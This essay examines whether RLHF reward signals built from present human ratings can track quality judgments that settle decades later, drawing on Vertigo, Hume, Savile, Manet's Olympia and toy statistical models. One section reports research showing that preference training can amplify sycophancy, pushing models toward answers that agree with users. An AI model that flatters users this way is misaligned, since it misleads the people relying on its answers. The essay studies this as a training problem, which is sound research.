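# Can reward signals aim at judgments of quality that take decades to settle?

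## Reward signals and judgments that settle late

A reward signal is a number that an AI system is trained to maximize. For open-ended work such as essays, stories, pictures and research ideas, developers usually derive that number from people who compare two outputs and say which they prefer. They answer soon after seeing the work, but opinion about art, science and public policy can take decades to settle, and may settle far from the first reaction.

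Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* is an example. When it came out in 1958, the critic Penelope Houston wrote in the British magazine *Sight and Sound* that Hitchcock was "repeating himself in slow-motion" (*Vertigo archive review*). In 2012 the same magazine polled 846 critics, academics and other film professionals on the greatest films of all time, and *Vertigo* came first (British Film Institute, *Hitchcock’s Vertigo Topples Citizen Kane*, 2012).

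### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn people's reactions into a reward signal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. The process starts with a prompt, such as a request for a poem about winter, and two responses from a language model. A person picks the better poem. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score.

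The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, as Lambert explains, and that layer boils a prompt and its response down to a single number. Nobody tells it what number a given poem deserves. The raters only said which of two poems was better, so something has to connect scores with choices. That something is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

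P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose poem A has a score of 2 and poem B a score of 1. The difference of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

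Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become more probable under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. If 73 in every 100 raters pick A, the average penalty is smallest when the gap between the scores is about 1. The fitted scores in effect summarize how often people like these raters pick one kind of output over another.

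Most reward signals are built from much more mundane material than *Vertigo*. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for general-purpose reasoning models, builds its reward model on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an existing language model, and trains it in a single pass over the human choices because longer training did not give better results. The recipe treats the resulting score as a proxy for the "quality" of a response (quotation marks in the original).

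The next step uses the reward model to train the model that writes. The writing model responds to prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the writing model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Human raters need not see any of the outputs at this stage. If they were biased toward neat endings, for example, the reward model can apply that bias to stories they never saw.

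The textbooks acknowledge that preference data can be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, in a particular cultural context, and warns that a labeler may reward a confident but wrong answer. The slides of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* add that preferences drift during and after labeling, which is the *Vertigo* problem on a very short time scale.

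The usual tests of a reward model would probably miss a problem like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration (whether predictions made with 73% confidence are right about 73% of the time) and the behavior it produces downstream. But the held-back comparisons normally come from the same pool of raters, at about the same time, as the training data. A reward model trained on film reviews from 1958 could predict other 1958 reviews very well and still rank *Vertigo* low.

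### Rewards that a machine can check at once

Some tasks hardly need raters because software can check the results. Developers can run a program against tests, and software called a proof checker can verify every logical step of a formal proof. Developers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, credit them with large gains in mathematical reasoning and code generation, but say they are hard to apply to open-ended tasks such as coming up with research ideas, which have no correct answer to check against. Checkable answers can also be used to train a learned scorer, as in the outcome reward models Lambert describes, which train on solutions labeled "correct" or "incorrect" instead of on human preferences.

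A proof checker gives a quick result that stays correct, since a proof that is valid in 2026 will still be valid in 2051. But even in mathematics, this result covers only part of what people care about. It establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms. Other mathematicians may need years to judge whether the theorem is interesting or opens up anything new.

AI systems seem to do much better on tasks whose results can be checked. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where they say progress has been rapid, and on open-ended ones. They cite the first results of their own evaluations, in which frontier AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

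This is early evidence, and Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat the test with newer models. It also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the reward signal. Open-ended research is longer and messier than a coding problem, and an agent could fail at it for that reason alone. The reviewers were also giving an early opinion. That hardly matters if the papers were plainly bad, but if one of them was strange in a way that would look important in 2040, a panel in 2026 might well have turned it down too.

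### Three possible targets

A developer who wants a model to write "good" stories could mean any of these:

- **What raters like now.** Present raters are the people who give their judgment when the work is new, or soon after.
- **What people will judge later.** The later verdict is the judgment that informed people broadly share decades afterwards.
- **Quality itself.** This is how good the story is, whatever anybody thinks of it at any date.

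RLHF usually aims at what raters like now. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this complaint about image generators, arguing that their reward models serve an imaginary person with the average taste of all humanity. They also point out that Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were rejected at first and recognised later. A reward model trained on the judgments of those movements' first audiences would have given the work low scores.

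The later verdict also changes, though it looks like a better target for a reward signal. *Vertigo* tied for 11th place in the 1972 poll, according to Matthews in *Vertigo rises*. It was 7th in 1982 and first in 2012. In 2022 it fell to second, seven votes short of first place, as the BFI's *Vertigo (1958)* reports. Among its 2012 supporters who voted again, 57 dropped the film and 54 kept it, while 140 of its 208 votes came from new voters. The electorate had also changed earlier, growing from 144 voters in 2002 to 846 in 2012. Part of the apparent change in critics' opinions therefore comes from the magazine polling different people. The first reaction to the film was mixed, according to AP's *'Vertigo' trumps 'Citizen Kane' in critics poll* (2012).

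Anyone who wants to train on "the later verdict" therefore has to say whose verdict, and at what date.

Matthews went through the reversal himself. He saw *Vertigo* on its re-release in 1984 and found it mildly disappointing. Twenty years later he had to teach it to undergraduates, and everything he had thought wrong with the film suddenly seemed right. By then French critics had long since won the argument that a popular entertainer like Hitchcock could be a serious artist. Matthews may have finally seen what was in the film, or his profession may have taught him what to see. His account fits both readings. The same doubt applies to the test of time in general, the idea that esteem which survives for generations is evidence of quality.

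Most people would probably choose quality itself as the target, but nobody has a way to measure it without relying on someone's judgment. Researchers can use historical records to measure how far early judgments differ from later ones. Closing that gap would make AI systems better at producing work that people still value years later. It would improve the work itself only to the extent that later judges assess quality more accurately than early ones.

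### Label delay

Suppose a developer accepts the later verdict as the target and decides that 25 years is long enough to wait. A story from 2026 would then get its label in 2051. Developers replace their models within months. At one replacement every six months, the model that wrote the story would be 50 generations old by the time it was labeled, and nobody would still be running it.

Reinforcement learning needs more than one round of feedback, so the delays add up. The model writes, gets a score, changes a little, and writes again. Three rounds with a 25-year wait in each would end in 2101.

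Even twenty-five years may not be enough. *Vertigo* was in 7th place after 24 years and reached first after 54, and a 54-year wait would put the label for a 2026 work in 2080. A developer could wait less, since the film was in joint 11th place after 14 years, already a long way from Houston's review. But every year cut from the wait brings the label closer to the first reaction, which the developer was trying to avoid. Hiring more raters doesn't help either, because asking a million people in 2026 would only measure the opinions of 2026 more precisely.

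One way around the delay is to use old works. In 2026, 25-year verdicts already exist for everything from 2001 or earlier, and a reward model could learn from those. Another is to find a proxy, a sign visible now that tends to go with later esteem. Both approaches rest on the assumption that early signs will be connected to lasting reputation for new work, including work by machines, in the same way as in the past. Nobody can check that assumption directly on the stories of 2026 until 2051.

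### Why art, science and policy belong together

In all three fields, early opinions are plentiful and easy to get, but people trust later opinions more, and those can come decades afterward. The fields differ in what the later opinions are about and why they take so long.

Judgments of art are about taste, so no event outside the audience settles whether *Vertigo* is a great film. The judgment takes a long time to settle because critics have to argue, teachers have to put the film on a course, and viewers like Matthews have to watch it again.

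In science, later opinion of a paper depends largely on how other researchers use it. They learn what it is worth by trying to build on it, which takes as long as the follow-up work does. Tong and colleagues therefore treat citation counts as a research community's verdict and train a reward model on them. Outside evidence also constrains judgments in science more than in art, since an experiment can fail when somebody else tries it.

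In public policy, the later opinion is about consequences. A preschool program affects its pupils whether or not anyone approved of it at the start, but it takes decades to see what they earn at forty. Even then, a judge of the program has to work out what would have happened without it. Medicine has a similar but shorter delay. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the argument that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they ask whether testing could become faster, for instance through computer simulation. A simulation would be a proxy for trial results, and it could be judged by a clear standard, which is whether it predicts what happens in patients.

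Judgments of art can't be checked against outcomes, as judgments of a medical treatment can be checked against what happens to patients. If early and late opinion differed only about art, one could say that tastes had changed and nobody had made a mistake. It is much harder to say that about a policy that its first judges praised and that turned out, thirty years later, to have hurt the people it was meant to help.

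## Does lasting reputation reveal quality or create it?

Aiming a reward at the later verdict makes sense if later judges notice something in a work that its first judges missed, but much less sense if a few early admirers ran the schools and publishing houses and taught everyone else to agree with them. Philosophers and critics have argued about which of these happens since the eighteenth century, mostly using poems as examples.

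### The case for waiting

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume begins with the proverb that there is no disputing about taste. Unlike a belief, which can be false because it refers to something outside the mind, a feeling of pleasure refers only to itself, so a thousand people can feel differently about a poem without any of them being wrong. Hume agrees that beauty lies in the feeling and not in the object, but he notices that nobody follows the proverb consistently. If someone ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton, people would find it as absurd as the claim that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

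Hume needs a way to prefer one feeling to another, and he looks for it in experience. He thinks human minds are similar enough that certain qualities in a work naturally please them. The rules of art are generalizations about what has pleased people in every country and age. One person's reaction is weak evidence about those qualities, because a bad mood or a lapse of attention can spoil it, as a fever spoils the taste of food.

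Time helps because most of the things that distort a judgment belong to a particular time and place. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while. Rivals envy a good one, and even knowing him personally can lower people's opinion of his work. These influences don't affect foreigners or later generations. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London, despite changes of government, religion and language. Hume concludes that admiration that outlasts all those changes must come from the poem and from human nature.

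Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, people with good sense, delicacy, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Practice and comparison sharpen this sensitivity, since a person who has seen few paintings will admire a crude one for its bright colors. Good sense lets a critic see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. To be free from prejudice, the critic has to set aside friendships, rivalries and the customs of his own country.

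A rater who picks between two poems after one reading is in the position that worried Hume. He describes a "flutter or hurry of thought" on first reading, and a florid kind of beauty that pleases at once but soon loses its appeal. A developer could fix some of this without waiting decades, by hiring experienced readers and asking them to reread the poems a week later. The argument still depends on time, but only because every reader a developer can hire belongs to the present age.

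Hume's way of finding true judges looks circular. He says the best way to establish someone's delicacy is to appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed on, but good works are the ones true judges like, and true judges are the people who like good works. The philosopher Richard Shusterman (1989) calls the circularity "familiar" and notes that other philosophers have tried to remedy it. Hume answers that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. That works fairly well for practice and comparison, because one can ask what a critic has read. It works less well for delicacy, because a poem contains nothing like the key in the barrel that proved Hume's wine tasters right.

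Hume also thought that calling John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling Ogilby the equal of Milton. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic, and many readers would rank it above anything by Addison. This reflects badly on Hume as a judge but doesn't undermine his theory, since later readers corrected his mistake.

### When survival counts as evidence

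Anthony Savile's *The Test of Time* (1982) turned the old idea into a definition with conditions. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, sets them out roughly as follows:

- The work survives for a sufficiently long period.
- It survives in people's attention. A picture forgotten in an attic doesn't count, while a lost picture that people know from a good reproduction can.
- People attend to it as a work of art and for its own sake. A high price is no reason to count it, and neither is its use as a comparison. Scholars who read minor Italian poets only to see how far Dante surpassed them are not keeping those poets alive in the relevant sense.
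- It survives under an appropriate interpretation.

The definition doesn't include quality. In a review of the book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Peter Lamarque explains how Savile connects survival to greatness. New forms of art keep displacing old ones, and people gradually lose the understanding needed to appreciate a work. Savile argues that depth and beauty resist these pressures best, because people of every period want to understand things and find coherence in them. On this view, greatness best explains why a work lasted. The inference holds only if nothing else explains the work's survival equally well.

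Robson gives a counterexample to the conditions. William McGonagall, a Victorian poet, wrote verses about the Tay Bridge disaster that publishers still print more than a century after his death. People read them for their own sake and as poetry, but they do so because the verses are spectacularly bad. Robson therefore proposes asking whether a particular judgment, such as the judgment that Dante is excellent, endures among suitable critics in different periods. A developer would need to ask the same question, because a label that counted editions or page views would give McGonagall a high score.

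Robson also holds that passing the test is evidence of excellence, but failing it shows very little. Fire and damp destroy good works, and critics have dismissed others because of the artist's sex, race or class. A developer who trains a reward model to prefer a famous poem of 1820 to a forgotten one is therefore treating obscurity as a judgment, when perhaps no competent critic ever read the forgotten poem. Pairs that critics in several periods had read and compared would be safer.

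The condition about interpretation causes more trouble. Savile requires a work to survive under the best reading available when it was new. Lamarque objects in the London Review of Books that this seems to exclude the Bible, which every age has reinterpreted. He also suspects that Savile sometimes saves his conclusion by declaring that sentimental or vulgar works don't survive in the right way. That would put a judgment of quality into a definition meant to avoid one.

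### How a work stays in circulation

In *Contingencies of Value*, Barbara Herrnstein Smith (1988) argues that a text lasts through a process similar to natural selection, in which readers, changing conditions and the ways a culture selects works and passes them on continuously interact. She denies that a classic lasts because successive generations recognize its timeless virtues. She also rejects the cruder theory that establishment institutions conspired to keep certain books alive.

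The literary scholar David Miall summarizes Barbara Herrnstein Smith's argument in his notes *Herrnstein Smith & Fish vs. Dasenbrock*. A work first suits the needs of some audience. When conditions change, it may fade, or it may survive for reasons largely unrelated to its original appeal. If it survives, readers play down the features they have come to dislike and emphasize others, often its form. Teachers then use it as a touchstone, and it helps shape the taste by which people judge it. Mootz (1994), in *Legal Classics*, also reports Smith's point that anthologizing a work helps establish its value as well as acknowledging it.

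Her main example is Shakespeare's sonnets. According to Shusterman, she describes how critics over the centuries, and she herself, changed their minds about the poems, and argues that new knowledge cannot explain all of these changes because readers' needs and circumstances changed too.

Much of the disagreement with Hume depends on how independent the later judges are. He treats Athens, Rome, Paris and London almost as separate trials of the same poem. But if Roman schools taught their pupils to admire Homer partly because Greeks did, and European schools learned from Roman books, the four are closer to a single trial. Hume partly supports Smith here. He says that many people perceive beauty only faintly until someone points it out to them, and that every convert to a great poet wins over others. We would see the same pattern whether good judges were helping others see a poem's quality or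 people were following a fashion. Agreement between traditions that had little contact would be better evidence than a long-lasting reputation in one tradition, and Robson says in passing that it would make the test more secure.

Accident can do much to establish a lasting reputation, even when no school or social interest promotes the work. The psychologist James Cutting, quoted in *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, assumes that canonical paintings deserve their place but that many others deserve it just as much. He calls historical accident "a major force in canon formation", though he says he has no space to defend the claim. His experiments concern the next step, in which repeated exposure makes people like what they have often seen. The philosopher Aaron Meskin and his colleagues, who ran their own exposure experiment, reply that artistic value could cause both the liking and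 the exposure.

Other realists, who think that some works really are better than others, dispute Smith's argument directly. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1989) objects that her changing responses to the sonnets prove only that her responses changed. This is correct, but it doesn't help anyone judge how good the sonnets are. Charles Altieri (1983), in *An Idea and Ideal of a Literary Canon*, argues that some canonical works can transcend any single structure of social interest. Miall makes a more empirical objection in *Smith 1988*, saying that studies of actual readers show them reading in their own ways when no teacher is in charge, while a text's formal features still shape what they notice.

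Mootz discusses the critic Laurence Lerner, who went back to women poets whom earlier anthologists had ignored and found that he was recovering them by the same criteria already applied to men. If so, the old list was unfair, but the standards behind it could still identify good poems it had missed. Smith could answer that the same institutions had taught Lerner his criteria. Even then, Lerner's case would show that critics can use a standard to correct the list it came from.

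Shusterman probably offers the best answer. He accepts much of Smith's attack on absolute standards but says she overstates it. A judgment can depend on human needs and culture without being random, and Smith herself recognizes that some values vary much less than others between people and circumstances. Researchers can then try to measure, field by field, how far a given reputation depends on schooling or exposure.

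### Four readings of a later verdict

When a work's reputation changes over fifty years, there are at least four things that could have happened, and they call for different rewards.

Later judges may have better information than the author's contemporaries had. They have reread the work, compared it with what came after, and are no longer influenced by old hostility toward the author. Hume explained lasting reputation this way. If he is right, the later verdict is a good target, and developers should train on it where it exists. Where it doesn't, they should try to give present raters some of the same advantages.

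Or the audience may have **changed its standards**. Jerome McGann (1983, *Critical Inquiry*) explains Christina Rossetti's reputation this way. In his account, she made her name in the 1860s and 1870s, when a religious movement that looked forward to Christ's second coming was at its height in England. By the time critics settled on a modern canon of religious verse, that movement had become marginal, and they read her with expectations from other traditions. Either group of readers may not have been mistaken. Hume allows for something similar when he says that a person may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, with no standard to decide between them. Developers should therefore specify which audience's judgment a reward is meant to track. Predicting the taste of 2051 is a reasonable forecasting task, but the later date doesn't make that taste better. A developer who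 thinks it will be better, for example because people will have become more humane, needs a separate argument for that.

Under **accumulated advantage**, early attention brings more attention, and a small lead grows into a large one. Bach's revival partly fits this pattern, because his reputation came before his audience. Joseph Kerman, in the same issue of *Critical Inquiry*, says that a biography by J. N. Forkel established Bach as the archetypal German master before publishers had printed *The Well-Tempered Clavier*. But the story also fits better information as an explanation, since hardly anyone could judge music that was not in print. If accumulated advantage explains lasting reputation, a reward should aim at the esteem a work would have won with the same exposure as its rivals. That requires collecting records of print runs, prizes and reading lists and adjusting for them. Otherwise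 the reward model will learn the features of works that get promoted. If its scores determine which new works people see, it may also help create the reputations it predicts.

In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, the economist Victor Ginsburgh (2003) draws on Hume and Savile to treat later reputation as an imperfect measure of quality. He sees no specific reason why people compiling lists of great films should be swayed by judgments made twenty to fifty years earlier. Accumulated advantage would be such a reason, though it is easy to overlook. An award can keep a film in circulation until the list-makers see it, which would make early prizes look like better guides to lasting work than they are.

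The remaining possibility is that works survive by luck. A library burns down, or an editor happens to open one manuscript and not another. Such luck weakens a reward signal but doesn't necessarily make it favor worse work. Suppose the better of two poems would win 90% of the time after a fair reading, but chance settles half of all pairs at even odds. The better poem then wins 70% of the time (half of 90% plus half of 50%). In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the scores falls from about 2.2 to 0.85, but the better poem still scores higher. A developer should therefore use many pairs and not rely on any single one. If luck settled every pair, the model should give all the poems the same score, and the developer should find another target.

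An advantage tied to a visible trait doesn't average out like this. If anthologists favored men, and men of the period tended to write in a certain style, the reward model would keep rewarding that style no matter how many pairs it was trained on.

Most real reputations, including that of *Vertigo*, probably involve a mixture of these readings, but the readings lead to different predictions. If early judges lacked information that later judges had, then giving it to them should lead them to agree with the later judges. If standards had changed instead, the early judges should not change their judgment. Under accumulated advantage, giving a different work the early exposure should produce a different winner.

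### Science and policy

Hume thought that the test of time worked better for poetry than for science. Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes had each given way to a successor, he wrote, while Terence and Virgil kept an undisputed hold on readers. But he judged science by whether people keep believing a theory, which is a poor guide to its importance. A theory can be very useful and then be replaced by a better one it made possible.

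Shusterman points out that Smith's argument covers truth as well as beauty. Institutions do affect which results scientists hear about, but they can't make a failed experiment work. Luck also does less permanent damage in science than in literature, because another researcher can rediscover a lost theorem, while nobody is likely to write a lost poem again. These limits on institutions and luck apply more to whether a result is judged true or useful than to how famous it becomes. Scientists may cite a paper because it is well known, so a reward for scientific importance should give more weight to later work that depends on a result than to passing mentions of it.

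The argument that later judges are better informed is strongest for policy, since they can see what happened to people. But a policy's survival is poor evidence that it worked. A subsidy creates recipients who will defend it whether or not it achieves its purpose. Law also has a version of the touchstone problem. Mootz treats *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English contract case from 1854, as a legal classic, meaning a text that shapes present concerns and also gives people a reference point for revising them. Lawyers who assess such a case are partly using ideas they learned from it.

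Luck works differently in policy, because a wise decision can fail to produce a good result. If a city builds a barrier against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 78% chance that no such flood will come in 25 years. People will then most likely decide that the city wasted its money, even if the barrier was well worth the price. A reward for wise policy would have to score each decision on the risks that people could have known about when they made it, and use the outcomes of many such decisions to check whether the risk estimates were accurate.

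## When present ratings miss the later verdict: the statistical argument

Present ratings can miss the later verdict through random error or because most raters share a bias. Adding raters will average out the random error but leave the shared bias unchanged. A gap between what a reward signal favors and the later verdict is called mistargeting if it doesn't shrink as developers add present raters.

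### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a present rater gives each new story a rating P, where

P = Q − bN + e

Q is how highly later judges will value the story. N is how unfamiliar the story is to present raters, and b is how heavily they mark it down for that. The last term, e, is noise from things like a bad mood or a hurried reading. Q, N and e are independent of one another and follow bell curves centered on zero, and Q and N each have a variance of 1. Every number in this example is invented.

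Suppose b is 0.5 and the noise has a variance of 1. The variance of P is then 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. If a developer keeps the top 1% of stories by P, their ratings average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, as in any bell curve. Q rises by an average of 1/1.5 points for each standard deviation of P, so the chosen stories have a mean Q of about 1.78. Their mean N is −0.5 times their mean Q, or about −0.89.

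Averaging several raters reduces the noise and leaves the other two terms alone:

| How the developer picks the top 1% | Mean Q | Mean N |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per story | +1.78 | −0.89 |
| Ten raters per story | +2.29 | −1.15 |
| Unlimited raters | +2.38 | −1.19 |
| The later verdict itself | +2.67 | 0 |

More raters clearly improve average quality here, but they can exclude good unfamiliar work. Suppose a story has a Q of 3, which only about one in 740 stories exceeds, and an N of 2, which makes it very strange. Its expected rating is 3 − 1 = 2. With one rater per story, the cutoff for the top 1% is 3.49, so the story gets in only if the rater's error adds at least 1.49, which happens about 7% of the time. With unlimited raters, the cutoff drops to 2.60, but the story scores exactly 2 and never gets in.

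Noise can also produce something that looks like bias. If b is zero, so that nobody minds unfamiliar work, and each story again has one rater, the top 1% have an average rating of 3.77 and an average Q of 1.88. Later judges will think half as highly of these stories as the first raters did, even though the first raters had no shared bias. This is regression to the mean. A prizewinner's fading reputation is therefore weak evidence of mistargeting. A trait shared by the overlooked works would be better evidence.

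Even that comparison can mislead. Suppose Q and N have a correlation of 0.5, so the stories that later judges value most tend to be unfamiliar at first. With b at 0.5 and unlimited raters, the chosen stories have exactly average unfamiliarity, and nothing seems wrong with them. But the stories that later judges would have chosen have a mean N of about 1.33. To find the bias, a researcher has to compare the stories chosen early with those later judges would choose, rather than with the average story.

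The sign and size of b will vary from field to field. Some raters may be bored by familiar work and mark it down instead. In science, there is evidence that novel papers receive their citations late.

### What more ratings can find out

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result that the average of m independently sampled annotators is an unbiased estimate of their population's preference, with a variance that falls as 1/m. If 70% of present readers prefer story A to story B, a sample of 100 will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points and a sample of 10,000 by about 0.5. But if only 30% of readers in 2051 will prefer A, the estimates from both samples will be about 40 points away from the later verdict.

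Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true target and had it label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from these labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. In a noisy version of the experiment, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. The quality of the picks still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it had without the noise. In their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the possible gain by only about 1.4.

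The progress is real because the labels matched the target except for random error. If the labels had come from raters who marked down unfamiliar work, the same curve would have shown progress toward P.

Comparing raters with each other can reveal differences between their biases, but not a bias they all share. If one rater marks unfamiliar stories down by 0.3 and another by 0.7, their choices will reveal that the second is harsher by 0.4. But the choices would look the same if the true figures were 0 and 0.4 and unfamiliar stories really were 0.3 worse. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust training for annotators' biases, proves that labels determine those biases only up to a common offset. Something outside the labels has to fix the offset, such as an assumption about the starting model or a requirement on its outputs. For the later verdict, the natural choice would be old works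 whose reputations have already settled.

There is some direct evidence that raters share a taste for the familiar, which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls typicality bias. The paper models the reward as true usefulness plus α times typicality plus noise, which is the toy model with the sign of N reversed. It measures typicality by how probable a text is according to a language model with no preference training. It tests this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters found the more typical text more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one language model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

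The ratings are of an assistant's answers, whose quality depends on more than correctness. Typical wording may be clearer, in which case readers in 2051 would prefer it too. So the study makes a positive b plausible for present raters but doesn't show how much of it later judges would reject.

Training can turn such a mild preference into a strong one. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that under the usual RLHF objective, where β is the penalty on moving away from the reference model, the best policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model produces one twice as often as the other. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the trained model produces the common joke four times as often. If β is half as large, the ratio is eight to one. This can happen even if the reward model reproduces its raters' preferences perfectly.

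*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about raters who favor answers that agree with the user. In an idealized case with unlimited data and a flexible reward model, whether training shifts the model toward agreeable answers or true ones depends only on which kind the raters systematically favor. Their random errors don't affect the direction.

### The Salon Effect

Jun Li (2026) applies the argument to art history in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. Li compares preference-trained image generators to the Paris Salon of the 1860s, the official exhibition of French art. Li argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste of that decade would have scored Édouard Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting, and would have been "right about then, wrong about history". Li uses the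 term Salon Effect for the way fitting a model to present preferences suppresses work that current taste rejects, and argues that such rejection has historically been necessary for new movements to form.

The example is a thought experiment, but we can check parts of it against the historical record. Critics hated *Olympia* in 1865, and the insults listed by The Brooklyn Rail (2025) include "putrified", "childish" and "a corpse". Manet complained about the insults to his friend Charles Baudelaire, according to Smarthistory's *They are raining insults upon me!*. The French state acquired the painting only in 1890, after Claude Monet had organized a public subscription, and it reached the Louvre in 1907.

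The jury of the 1865 Salon, however, accepted *Olympia*. The art historians Harris and Zucker say the jurors disapproved of its subject but let it in because of the stir over Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass*, which the jury had refused in 1863. Floyd writes in *The Puzzle of Olympia* that Manet fully expected a success and that the critics' reaction shocked him.

The labels for "Parisian taste" therefore depend on whom a developer asks and what the developer records. A reward model trained on the jury's decisions would have learned that *Olympia* was acceptable, while one trained on newspaper reviews would have learned that it was dreadful. Li is probably right about a model trained on what people liked, since even the jurors seem not to have liked the painting, but the official exhibition in Li's title did hang it.

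Unfamiliarity is also only part of what upset people. Manet borrowed the composition from Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, and the reclining nude was a traditional theme. Google Arts & Culture's *Olympia* attributes the scandal to the subject as well as the technique, because Manet had turned Venus into a contemporary prostitute who looks straight at the viewer. Moral offense would lower a rating in the same way as unfamiliarity does in the formula, so a developer who corrected only for how unusual a picture looked might still have rejected *Olympia*.

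Li also makes the stronger historical claim that entrenched aesthetic regimes at first rejected every movement that overturned them, citing Impressionism, Cubism and the Bauhaus. The Renaissance doesn't count, because patrons largely welcomed it. This claim seems hard to falsify, because if the established institutions had welcomed Cubism, a historian would probably say that it had grown out of the old regime instead of overturning it.

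Even if lasting works were often refused, it doesn't follow that refused works often last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that juries see a million works and that 1 in 1,000 will last. They refuse 60% of the works that will last and 50% of the rest:

| | Will last | Won't last | Share that will last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 600 | 499,500 | 0.12% |
| Accepted | 400 | 499,500 | 0.08% |

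Before the jury's decision, a work had a 0.10% chance of lasting. A refusal raises that to 0.12%. If juries had refused every work that went on to last, as Li's claim about movements might suggest, a refused work would still have only a 0.20% chance. Most refused works are forgotten, as are most accepted ones, because few works of any kind last.

Rewarding a model for producing what raters dislike would therefore be a terrible idea. In the toy model with unlimited raters, the bottom 1% of stories by rating have a mean Q of about −2.38. Since P + bN = Q + e, the sensible correction is to add back the penalty for unfamiliarity, which requires a measure of N and a good estimate of b. Li prefers to leave the reward unchanged and have a human collaborator set constraints for the model to respond to, because, in Li's view, styles arise in response to particular material and social conditions. That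 might well produce more interesting pictures, but somebody would still have to choose among them.

### When a prediction changes the reception

The 1865 jury was reacting partly to how an earlier jury's decision had been received. The toy model leaves out such effects because it treats Q as fixed before anyone rates anything. Under accumulated advantage, early ratings influence what later judges value.

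*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded this area of machine learning in 2020. When a recommendation system predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service's prediction can instead make itself wrong, because drivers switch to a road that is predicted to be empty and fill it.

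In ordinary machine learning, the goal is to find the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model is in use, so each model must be judged on the data its own deployment produces. A developer can lower this error by predicting people's existing behavior better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing that behavior so that it becomes easier to predict, which they call steering.

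Suppose a bookselling platform predicts what share of readers will admire a new novel in 25 years. If it predicts 80%, it puts the novel on its front page, schools notice, and 80% of readers eventually admire it. If it predicts 10% for the same novel, hardly anyone sees the book and only 10% admire it. Either prediction comes true. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that if the outcome responds continuously to the published prediction, at least one possible prediction will be correct when published. There may be several, and the theorem doesn't identify which is best for readers.

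A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment created. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to replace them, even when another model would have had a smaller error on the data from its own deployment. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the more extreme result that a predictor can be very well calibrated on the outcomes it influences and still have the largest possible error by the performative measure.

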